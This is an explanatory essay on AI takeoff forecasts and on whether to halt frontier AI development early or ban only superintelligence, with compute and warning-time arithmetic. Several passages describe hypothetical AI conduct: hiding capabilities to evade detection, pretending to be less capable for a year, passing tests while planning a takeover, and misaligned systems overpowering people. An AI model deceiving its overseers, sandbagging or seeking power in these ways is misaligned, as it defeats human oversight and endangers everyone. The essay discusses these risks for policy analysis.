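# Sudden or gradual AI progress, and whether to halt AI development early or ban only superintelligence

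## The two policies and the two forecasts

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several leading AI companies say they aim to. Many researchers think it could escape human control and even cause human extinction, but they disagree about what governments should forbid and how soon. Some want an early halt, which would stop the training of the most advanced AI models while they are still well below superintelligence, without waiting for proof of a specific danger. Others want a superintelligence ban, which would outlaw building superintelligence but not restrict the development of weaker AI.

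Writers often trace this disagreement to different forecasts about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. If capability jumps during takeoff, there may be little warning, which seems to favour stopping early. If each system is only somewhat better than the one before, people may see trouble coming and can perhaps wait safely.

### Training and compute

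A frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) consists mostly of numbers called weights, which developers set with an algorithm rather than by hand. They start with random values and have the model predict the next word or word fragment (a "token") in a piece of text. The algorithm then measures the error and shifts the weights very slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, a stage they call pretraining. In post-training, they then show the model examples of good answers and reward it for completing tasks such as fixing a program or solving a mathematics problem.

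Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that modern systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, and stress that nobody can say with any certainty why a model made a particular choice. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the best-known organisation campaigning for an early halt. Developers can predict a larger model's average error on text fairly well, but they learn which skills it has mostly by testing it after training.

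Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. For pretraining there is a simple rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens)

The 6 is the sum of about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, for the model to process each token, and about four more for the algorithm to work out the corrections. Training a model with 100 billion weights (10<sup>11</sup>) on 10 trillion tokens of text (10<sup>13</sup>) therefore takes about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. An NVIDIA H100, a standard AI chip of the mid-2020s, performs roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second in training. One such chip would take about 475 years to train the model, and ten thousand would take about seventeen days.

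That arithmetic is much of the reason compute appeals to people who want to limit AI. A developer has to plan the compute before a training run begins, so a regulator can set a limit in advance, whereas a limit on capability would apply only after someone had built and tested the model. Large runs also need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are hard to hide and, unlike software, depend on a narrow supply chain. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agreement notes that NVIDIA designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

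Compute is still only a proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a particularly dangerous model. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit meant to hold capability at one level would have to fall more than 200-fold in five years. They therefore want to restrict some AI research as well as large training runs. Developers can now also get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question, which a limit on training does not restrict.

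### The ban: the Statement on Superintelligence

The first widely publicised demand for a stop came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures, but Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) noted that Silicon Valley did not heed it. GPT-4 was the first model to take more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. By 2025 there were about thirty such models, according to an estimate that MIRI cites.

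The Future of Life Institute's next big petition, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025. It asks instead for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The operative text is a single sentence and specifies no compute limit, enforcement body or date. A short preamble contrasts the benefits that "innovative AI tools" may bring with AI companies' aim of building superintelligence.

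The coalition behind it was unusually broad. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) reported support from computer scientists, economists, evangelical leaders and conservative commentators. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, also signed. FLI's pages have shown totals of 71,390 and 134,015 signatures.

The text is short, but accounts differ on how much its signatories were asking for. The launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026, as FLI's site now dates it), presented the initiative as an alternative to slowing AI down, with development redirected towards controllable tools for health, energy and education. In it, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the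 usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Semafor, however, described a ban on research that could lead to superintelligence, which would be considerably broader. The definition of superintelligence also differs. The preamble defines it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the announcement requires only "most", so a ban using the announcement's definition would apply sooner.

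The Statement is hard to enforce as worded because developers discover whether a system is superintelligent after they have trained it. A government that wanted to enforce the Statement would therefore have to ban something earlier and more measurable, such as training runs above a certain size or the use of AI to automate AI research, and the signatories did not specify which activity to forbid.

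### The early halt: MIRI's proposal

MIRI did pick one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the institute in 2000 under another name to build superintelligence, but he soon came to see superintelligence as a mortal danger. MIRI now holds, in *The Problem*, that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone, because nobody knows how to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

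MIRI wants superintelligence prohibited too. The first article of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would bind states not to develop it, and MIRI offers the draft as an example of the international agreement that many people have called for. A person could consistently sign the Statement and support the MIRI treaty. The dispute is over which AI development to prohibit and when the prohibition should take effect.

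The MIRI draft proposes a low limit that would take effect immediately. Scher and colleagues want to stop capability from advancing before anyone creates an AI that could automate AI research, and they would cap training compute below the level that developers had already used for several models by 2025. People could keep using existing models, and specialised systems such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis tools would remain legal. The halt might last for decades. Possible conditions for ending it include an alignment field with a years-long record of solving its problems, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. The technical conditions are stricter than the Statement's, but none of the draft's conditions directly matches the Statement's requirement of public consent.

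Scher and colleagues give several reasons to halt early rather than wait. No one can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous capabilities, so a limit set close to the danger could easily be too high. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to police where it is run as well as the training of new models, which requires far more intrusive inspection. Each year of delay also puts more AI chips in more places. The points about inspection and chips would hold even if capability grew smoothly, which suggests that the case for a halt does not rest on the forecast alone.

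They also acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. As a fallback, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its governance work describes an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and chip monitoring that governments would need to halt AI development. These would be built now, even if nobody yet agrees to use them. A halt remains MIRI's goal, and it was still campaigning for a global one in June 2026 (*Announcing*, 2026).

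Intermediate positions between the early halt and the ban include a conditional pause, which is a commitment to stop if a stated danger sign appears, and a controlled takeoff, which is continued development at a deliberately slow, supervised pace. Several calls made in 2026 are also intermediate. For example, more than 1,200 AI company employees asked for government help in building the means to slow down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and FLI's president demanded a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*).

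### The forecasts: sudden or gradual

The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual activities could therefore design better machines than humans can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument explains how progress could accelerate, but not how long the explosion would last or how much warning people would have.

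Yudkowsky forecast that an AI would become good enough at AI research to improve itself, that the improved version would be better at the research, and that this loop would run until a single system exceeded all of humanity combined. *More Was Possible*, Collier's 2025 review of a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, traces this forecast, nicknamed "FOOM", to essays written mostly between 2005 and 2008.

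In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the forecast with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog they then shared, *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that one small team might find a few deep insights and that its AI could then get far ahead of the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. He cited human evolution as evidence, since human and chimpanzee brains are built on much the same plan, yet only humans went to the Moon. Hanson replied that useful innovations are mostly small and numerous, and that they spread as firms copy one another and trade, so no single project gets far enough ahead to overpower everyone else. He too thought that change could be fast, and that machine intelligence might make the world economy double in weeks or months instead of every fifteen years or so. But he expected the whole economy to accelerate together, in public view.

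The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom modeled the speed of a takeoff as the effort and skill going into improving the system, divided by the system's "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. As the AI starts to contribute to its own improvement, the effort and skill increase, and progress accelerates unless recalcitrance increases too. Bostrom concluded that a takeoff, if it came, would probably be explosive. A fast takeoff would leave people hardly any time to deliberate, while a slow one would give them time to build new institutions and try different responses.

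Duration is an awkward way to frame the dispute. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, made the best-known case for gradual change in the 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world overnight, someone will have built a slightly worse one that is already transforming it less abruptly. The argument was that many well-funded groups are trying, and a slightly worse system is usually possible a little earlier. Christiano called this a "slow takeoff" and defined it by the pace of economic growth, but it was slow only compared with FOOM. Eight years later, Christiano was warning on a podcast about how fast capabilities were advancing, according to the weekly newsletter *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

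"Continuous" and "discontinuous" are clearer terms because they describe the shape of progress separately from its speed. A discontinuous takeoff contains a jump well above what earlier trends predicted. In a continuous takeoff, each system is only somewhat better than the one before, but the takeoff could still be over in months if new systems came every week. Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected very rapid change once AI could do AI research as well as people can. They differed mainly over how much change would already have happened by then.

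Collier and Yudkowsky disagree about whether this difference drives the choice of policy. Collier holds that MIRI's case for near-certain doom, and the drastic controls that follow from it, make little sense without a radical discontinuity. Yudkowsky, responding to an earlier version of the review, denied that the arguments depend on a fast takeoff. At most, the forecasts can settle the warning time, which is the interval between a danger sign that people could act on and the point where acting is too late. A ban that applies only at the threshold of superintelligence needs that interval to be long enough for governments to notice the sign, agree on what it means and stop the work.

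## What counts as a jump, and how much warning it leaves

When people forecast "sudden" AI progress, they may mean any of four things:

- Capability jumps off its trend.
- Capability stays on its trend, but the trend is very steep.
- Capability rises smoothly, but its effects on the world arrive all at once because it crosses some threshold.
- Warning time is short.

A jump, a steep trend or a threshold can shorten the warning time, but none of them has to. An early jump, well below the dangerous level, might even serve as the warning.

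### Jumps off the trend

Calling something a jump requires a trend to compare it with. One way to measure a jump is to count how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, arrived at once. The research group AI Impacts used this measure in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a search for abrupt advances in the history of technology. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in 5 years, which AI Impacts would record as a 95-year discontinuity.

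*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends and found that 20 of them contained jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Ten events, of which nuclear weapons are the most famous, produced jumps of more than a century that stood out clearly from the earlier trend. Explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power, and then the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times the power of TNT.

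Jumps are probably rarer than these figures suggest, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain them. Neither of their two AI cases showed a jump of ten years. One covered the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was AlexNet, the image-recognition program that helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012, though the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

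The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century British steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Grace puts it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But warships of the period had been growing at an accelerating rate, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this. So two people could agree on every measurement of AI capability but disagree about whether a new model was a jump, if only one of them thought progress was already accelerating.

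### Sudden effects from smooth progress

In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander illustrates the threshold case with a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. People can measure its IQ only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some improvement on a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes, although the growth rate is the same. Getting from 5 to 66 takes about two years and four months, so even a reader who understood what the journal article meant would have had little time to prepare.

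Alexander was explaining a position that Yudkowsky set out in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), in a line-by-line reply to "Takeoff speeds". Yudkowsky granted that every breakthrough has precursors. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did. But he denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. In one of his examples, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has a reason to behave well, because its operators would catch it, but it loses that reason once it is certain it can hide everything. That change could come from a slight gain in skill over a few hours of development.

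This pattern is well documented in older technologies. Aeroplanes gained speed and range gradually after 1903, but their speed had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The plane that did so in 1919 was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Intercontinental missiles later cut the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so any that can cross an ocean must be extremely fast.

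Grace points out that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted the missile jump. People can have plenty of warning before a threshold if they know which quantity to watch and roughly where the threshold lies. For missiles, they could work out both from physics. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for AI, and according to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky thinks the smooth curve may become apparent only in retrospect.

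### Measuring takeoff by economic growth

Christiano's "Takeoff speeds" proposed a test based on economic output, which avoids having to measure intelligence. It predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Output currently takes roughly 25 years to double. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. If Christiano is right, people will see several years of obviously extraordinary change before the most extreme change begins. The takeoff counts as fast if output goes straight from ordinary growth to doubling within a year. Around the time of the 2021 debate, Christiano put the chance of this at about one in three.

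A fast takeoff in this sense would have few precedents. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* searched all of economic history for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having previously doubled in a period four times as long. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as four thousand years. Another case probably occurred between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, but the records are sparse. The Industrial Revolution was not such a case.

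This is decent evidence that large economic changes usually build up gradually, but the exceptions weaken it. The start of agriculture, a possible exception, is one of the very few changes in history on the scale that people expect from advanced AI, so it matters more than an exception in an ordinary century would.

Daniel Kokotajlo, that search's corresponding author, doubts that output is the right thing to measure. He thinks the important date is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI, which could come years before growth speeds up. More capable AI would eventually cause both, but with different delays. Firms have to adopt AI, regulators have to allow it and industries have to reorganise before it can raise world output, whereas an AI seizing power would only need to overcome its opponents.

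Kokotajlo draws a historical comparison with European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and others could do little to reverse it. World output was still on roughly its old path, and growth did not really pick up until about 1850, so anyone relying on economic statistics for a warning would have got it 150 years late. Kokotajlo acknowledges that the analogy is loose, but it shows that power can shift decisively without much change in total output.

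Yudkowsky holds a more extreme version of this view: in Yudkowsky and Christiano, he expects growth to continue at about 5% a year until an AI abruptly kills everyone. Tom Davidson, who studied takeoff for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, takes the objection seriously but thinks the scenario unlikely. His post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives about a 15% chance that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when it first becomes able to disempower humanity. That corresponds to automating only about 6% of cognitive work, and companies will be trying hard to earn money from AI well before it can do the rest. Kokotajlo reports that Christiano also still expected growth to come first, partly because AI products can be developed and released much faster than older technologies.

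An economic boom on Christiano's scale would be excellent evidence that a takeoff had begun. The lack of a boom is much weaker evidence that a takeoff has not begun, because economic output could stay normal whether AI is still weak or is already strong but not yet widely used.

### A continuous takeoff lasting three years

Davidson also built the most detailed model of a takeoff without jumps. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. The model measures progress in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power:

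effective compute = quality of algorithms × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson first estimates how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do everything than AI that can do a fifth of it. The best guess is 10,000 times as much, but anything from 10 times to 100 million times seems plausible. If effective compute in the largest training run grew about threefold a year, it would take roughly eight years to grow 10,000-fold. Growth would probably be faster, because investors would spend more as AI became more useful and AI would do some of the research. With those effects included, Davidson's best-guess settings give about five years.

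Davidson ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. The median result was 2.9 years. The result was less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. Davidson expects superintelligence less than a year after full automation.

The model assumes that capability improves smoothly with compute and research, so we cannot use it to determine whether progress will be continuous. It does show how short a smooth takeoff might be. Astral Codex Ten compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down even though every point is almost level with the points a millimetre away.

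Davidson's central estimate may also be too long. He assumed that human-level AI would be very hard to train, and his model's median date for full automation was 2043. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he put the chance of a takeoff lasting under a year at about 25%, but said it would rise to about 40% if training human-level AI took 100,000 times less compute than he assumed. If human-level AI is easier to build, the takeoff is probably shorter too. Within this model, anyone who expects human-level AI much sooner than 2043 should also expect less time between the early signs and the end of the takeoff.

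Whether a takeoff looks smooth depends partly on whether one tracks the growth of AI's capabilities or the growth of its effects, which Davidson treats separately. If the AI is aligned, he weakly expects regulation, caution and the ordinary difficulty of adopting new technology to spread its effects over about ten years. If it is misaligned, the effects could come all at once, when AI systems realise that they can overpower people and try to do so.

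In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. In what she calls a classic fast takeoff, AI systems improve rapidly but smoothly for months while physical technology hardly changes. Then centuries' worth of inventions arrive within months or even days. This would look like a jump to people outside AI companies, but staff at an AI company would have seen the rapid improvement that led up to it.

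### Why the assumptions go together

Few people hold the four views separately. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit argues in *Continuity Assumptions* that people tend to expect either jumps everywhere or smooth change everywhere. Someone could expect AI to gain speed and skill gradually but acquire general reasoning all at once, but Kulveit says that a person who expects a jump in one important respect usually expects jumps in others. Such a person divides AI systems into those that cannot deceive their developers and those that deceive them undetectably, or into those too weak to help with alignment and those strong enough to kill everyone. A person who expects smooth change sees many systems in between.

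Kulveit suspects that these intuitions come from people's whole experience of mathematics and science, and that individual observations rarely change them. His example is Christiano and Yudkowsky, who had made little progress towards agreement by late 2021. He offers no survey to support this impression of his colleagues. If he is right, disputes about takeoff are often part of a wider dispute about whether lessons from today's AI will apply to much stronger AI, and better forecasts of speed would settle only part of the disagreement.

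Kulveit thinks the in-between systems are valuable because developers can learn from them. If deception develops gradually, a model will attempt it clumsily before it can do it well, and developers who test for it throughout training can stop when the attempts begin. A commenter asked whether that would help if an AI went from the level of a preschooler to superintelligence in 24 hours, which is continuous but very fast. Kulveit answered that it would, as long as the developers were monitoring closely and willing to halt. Another commenter replied that a continuous change is as bad as a jump once it outpaces people's ability to respond.

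Whether a takeoff leaves enough warning depends on who has to respond. An automatic monitor could stop a training run within minutes, so a one-day takeoff might still leave a careful company time to act, but it would leave a legislature none. For a superintelligence ban or a treaty, the time that matters is closer to one suggested by a commenter on *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, which runs from when senior officials "wake up" to what is coming until AI systems could take over if they tried.

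### A worked example

If capability doubles at a known rate, warning time is easy to calculate:

warning time = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(danger level ÷ level at which the sign appears)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the sign and the danger. Suppose we measure capability by an AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to do it. Suppose also that a clear danger sign appears at a time horizon of 8 hours, and that AI becomes too dangerous to stop at 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. That is a 64-fold increase, or six doublings. These levels are illustrative because nobody knows the real ones, but researchers have measured doubling times close to seven and four months.

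| Path from sign to danger (illustrative) | Warning time |
|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 7 months | 42 months |
| Each doubling takes 4 months | 24 months |
| The first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less than the one before | about 19 months |
| Each doubling takes 4 months, but a jump covers three of the six | 12 months |

The jump leaves the least warning time in this table, 12 months, but fast continuous progress can leave as little. The warning time would also be 12 months if every doubling took two months, and just under 12 if the first doubling took four months and each later one took 30% less time than the one before.

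The jump in the example is also small by historical standards. Three doublings at four months each equal one year of progress, whereas AI Impacts recorded only jumps of ten years or more. Chess programs could have made several jumps of this relative size without appearing in its results. We can therefore learn little from the historical record about how often jumps large enough to halve the warning time occur.

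Jumps are still worse in one respect, because a large enough jump could cover all six doublings and leave no warning, and nobody could predict it by extending the trend. On a steady path, a government that recognised the sign could at least estimate how long it had.

That estimate would depend on people noticing the sign promptly, since each doubling that passes unnoticed shortens the warning by one doubling time. An AI might cause this delay by hiding its abilities. Astral Codex Ten describes a hostile AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. It needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon, so its best strategy is to pretend to be less capable for a year. The warning would also be shorter if AI became unstoppable at a lower level than expected. If that level were 16 times the level of the sign instead of 64, the 24-month path would shrink to 16 months.

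Ordinary legislation is slow on this scale. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force 39 months later, in August 2024. Its first duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect a year after that. Only the slowest path in the table would have left time for the Act to come into force, and none would have lasted until those duties applied. Treaties can take as long. Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, and the Montreal Protocol, often cited as a model of quick international action, came into force about 43 months later, in January 1989.

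Governments can move much faster in an emergency. The United States enacted the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the agencies to carry it out already existed. Even 12 months might be enough to pass an emergency law against large training runs, but probably not to also reach agreement on it with rival countries and build an inspection system from scratch to enforce it.

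## The argument from sudden jumps to an early halt

If AI could pass from manageable to unstoppable in one step, a government that waited for a clear danger sign might never see one. The case for an early halt that starts from this worry has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI capability may jump, so that one new model, or a few in quick succession, crosses from a level people can control to a level they cannot.
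2. Tests on weaker models will not show where the dangerous level lies.
3. Governments would need longer to act than the jump would take.
4. Nobody could undo the failure.
5. Therefore any legal limit must sit well below the dangerous level.

The first premise is only that capability may jump. Someone who put the chance of a jump at one in five could still accept the conclusion, because the loss would be permanent. Scher and colleagues reason this way about extinction. They call even a 10% chance unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry and others already take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. But a halt would also deprive people of the benefits of better AI, so it matters how good the reasons for expecting a jump are.

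### Reasons to expect a jump

One reason to expect sudden jumps comes from human evolution, which Yudkowsky compared with AI in his 2008 debate with Hanson. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago, recently by evolutionary standards, and the human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. If that small change made humans so much more capable, a small change to an AI might also make it much more capable.

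Christiano replied in "Takeoff speeds" that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build technology, so large gains were available once it began to select for those abilities. AI companies look for useful abilities in every model they build, so they would probably find such gains earlier and in smaller steps. Another reply is that much of the difference is cultural. No human raised alone would get to the Moon, because getting there depends on what earlier generations learned. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, similarly treats technological progress as the work of the whole economy, in which nearly all people and machines already take part.

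The fossil record does not clearly show a jump in brain size. Brain volume in the human lineage grew from about 450 to about 1,350 cubic centimetres over some three million years. Human evolution is therefore better evidence that gradual growth can have sudden effects than that capability suddenly rises above its trend.

MIRI also gives reasons to think that AI will not stay near the human level for long. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, whereas a developer can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. These facts suggest that abilities far above the human level are possible, but an AI could still reach them in small steps.

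MIRI's evidence that AI would improve quickly comes partly from games. Within about a year, AI went from never having won a Go match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without studying human games, went from knowing nothing to far surpassing every human player in three days.

MIRI's essay *The Problem* generalised from such cases, claiming that AI "vastly outstrips" any human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, "or very soon afterwards". When the essay appeared on the forum LessWrong in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that this was false for Go, chess, mathematics, essay writing, programming, recognising dogs in pictures and shopping online. A commenter who defended the essay's broader point conceded that the sentence was "decidedly hyperbolic". By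 the commenter's dates, chess programs took around forty years to go from roughly comparable with people to seriously superhuman, Go programs about eight, and image recognition about five. The commenter still rated AI essays and code as comparable to human work in 2025, about five years after AI began producing them.

The same commenter defended a weaker claim. A picture-recognition program that makes too many mistakes for a job is useless for it. The first one accurate enough is also faster and cheaper than a person and never gets tired, so it overtakes people at that job almost at once. The commenter suggested rewriting the passage to say that people usually stop competing "within just a handful of years". MIRI's website still had the original sentence in September 2026.

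The correction matters because the slowest path in the earlier table of warning times lasted only three and a half years. If AI rivals human experts for a few years before far surpassing them, governments may get about as much warning as gradual progress would give them. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, argued in that discussion that human-level AI would make it far more obvious that AI was a huge deal, and might itself serve as the alarm. Games are also a favourable case for AI, because a program can easily play millions of them against itself and the rules settle who won. Few other tasks have both of these advantages.

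AI could also improve suddenly if someone finds an important insight that today's methods may lack. Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might come to learn as the brain does, makes this case in his 2025 essays "Foom & Doom". He doubts that language models will ever become superintelligent. He thinks the human brain relies on a fairly simple, general-purpose way of learning that nobody has yet worked out. He guesses that once somebody does, and the new kind of AI starts to do anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take between zero and thirty more person-years of research. A small team could do that in months, and years of measurements on language models would not have helped anyone predict it.

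This is the most direct route to a real jump, but there is little evidence for or against it because the method does not exist. One objection is that developers would probably combine any new way of learning with their existing language models, so its early versions would add to existing abilities rather than start a separate trend. Past breakthroughs have also been smaller. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, is one of the field's most important inventions. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at the usual rate. Losing two years of warning time would be serious, but Byrnes expects a much larger jump.

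### Why tests might miss the danger

The second premise is easier to support. Developers can forecast a larger model's average error on text, but according to the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, it is very hard to relate that error to a real ability, such as doing AI research unaided. The forecasts also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both are improving rapidly.

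Testing a finished model does not fully solve the problem, because testers may fail to draw out everything it can do, and test tasks may differ from real ones. By late 2025, AI companies had started to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. They were unsure about models they had already built, so their estimates for models several steps ahead deserve even less trust.

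Testing what an AI would do with power is harder still. MIRI compares it to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse high office. An AI that planned to behave well until it had a real chance to take over would pass. MIRI also worries that early attempts at deception will be so clumsy that observers dismiss all AI deception as harmless. Someone who expects deception to develop gradually, as Kulveit does, would see those clumsy attempts as the warning developers need. MIRI and Kulveit disagree about how much developers can learn from weak systems about the first critical try, meaning the first time safety methods must work on an AI that nobody could stop if those methods failed.

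### Why governments might act too late

Ordinary laws and treaties take years, but governments can act within weeks when everyone agrees that there is an emergency. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" argued that this agreement will not come in time. The essay starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm not only provides evidence of a fire but also makes the fire common knowledge, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

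Yudkowsky argued that no event will do the same for advanced AI. Experts may not see it coming even when it is close. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. After each new AI achievement, people can still say that the important part is missing. Those who say they will act once the danger is clear should therefore name the sign they are waiting for, and Yudkowsky doubted that most of them could.

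Part of Yudkowsky's argument is out of date, because worrying about AI in public no longer looks foolish. Hundreds of prominent people signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But the signatories did not agree on any event that should trigger a halt, and the lack of an agreed trigger was the more important part of his argument. Even unmistakable evidence might not be enough to bring about a halt. MIRI expects governments to become less willing to shut down the most advanced systems as the economy comes to depend on AI and a shutdown becomes more costly.

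The fourth premise explains why this delay would matter much more than in other fields. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably limited the number of nuclear powers, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons, and the world survived. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so an agreement that usually worked would not be good enough. Anyone who thinks people could contain or shut down a misaligned superintelligence will reject this premise, and without it the argument supports only ordinary caution.

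### How a superintelligence ban becomes an early halt

Suppose a government accepts all four premises but wants to ban only superintelligence. Like anyone enforcing the Statement on Superintelligence, it has to decide which training runs are illegal before they start. It could permit a run only if it was confident that the resulting model would not reach dangerous capabilities, and given the premises, it could be confident of that only for models well below the frontier.

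The MIRI draft puts this reasoning into legal terms. It defines superintelligence as any AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test whether an AI meets that definition, so the parties will presume that anyone who develops AI in breach of the training limits without authorisation is aiming for superintelligence. When they announced the draft, Scher and colleagues said that because they do not know where the point of no return lies, the agreement "effectively halts all work" that advances general AI. The MIRI Technical Governance Team compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the right response is to brake hard.

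How far below the danger the limit has to be depends on several things besides the jump. A rough formula is:

highest safe limit = lowest plausible danger level ÷ (size of jump × algorithmic progress during the delay)

Here the danger level is the training compute at which a model would become dangerous with today's algorithms. The size of the jump is the factor by which one breakthrough cuts the compute needed. Suppose the danger level could be anywhere from 10<sup>27</sup> to 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, and governments take two years to tighten a limit. If ordinary progress cuts the compute needed threefold a year, it would cut it ninefold over the delay. A breakthrough as large as the transformer would cut it by a further factor of 7.2, for a total of about 65. The limit should then be the low end of the range divided by that total, 10<sup>27</sup> ÷ 65, or about 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

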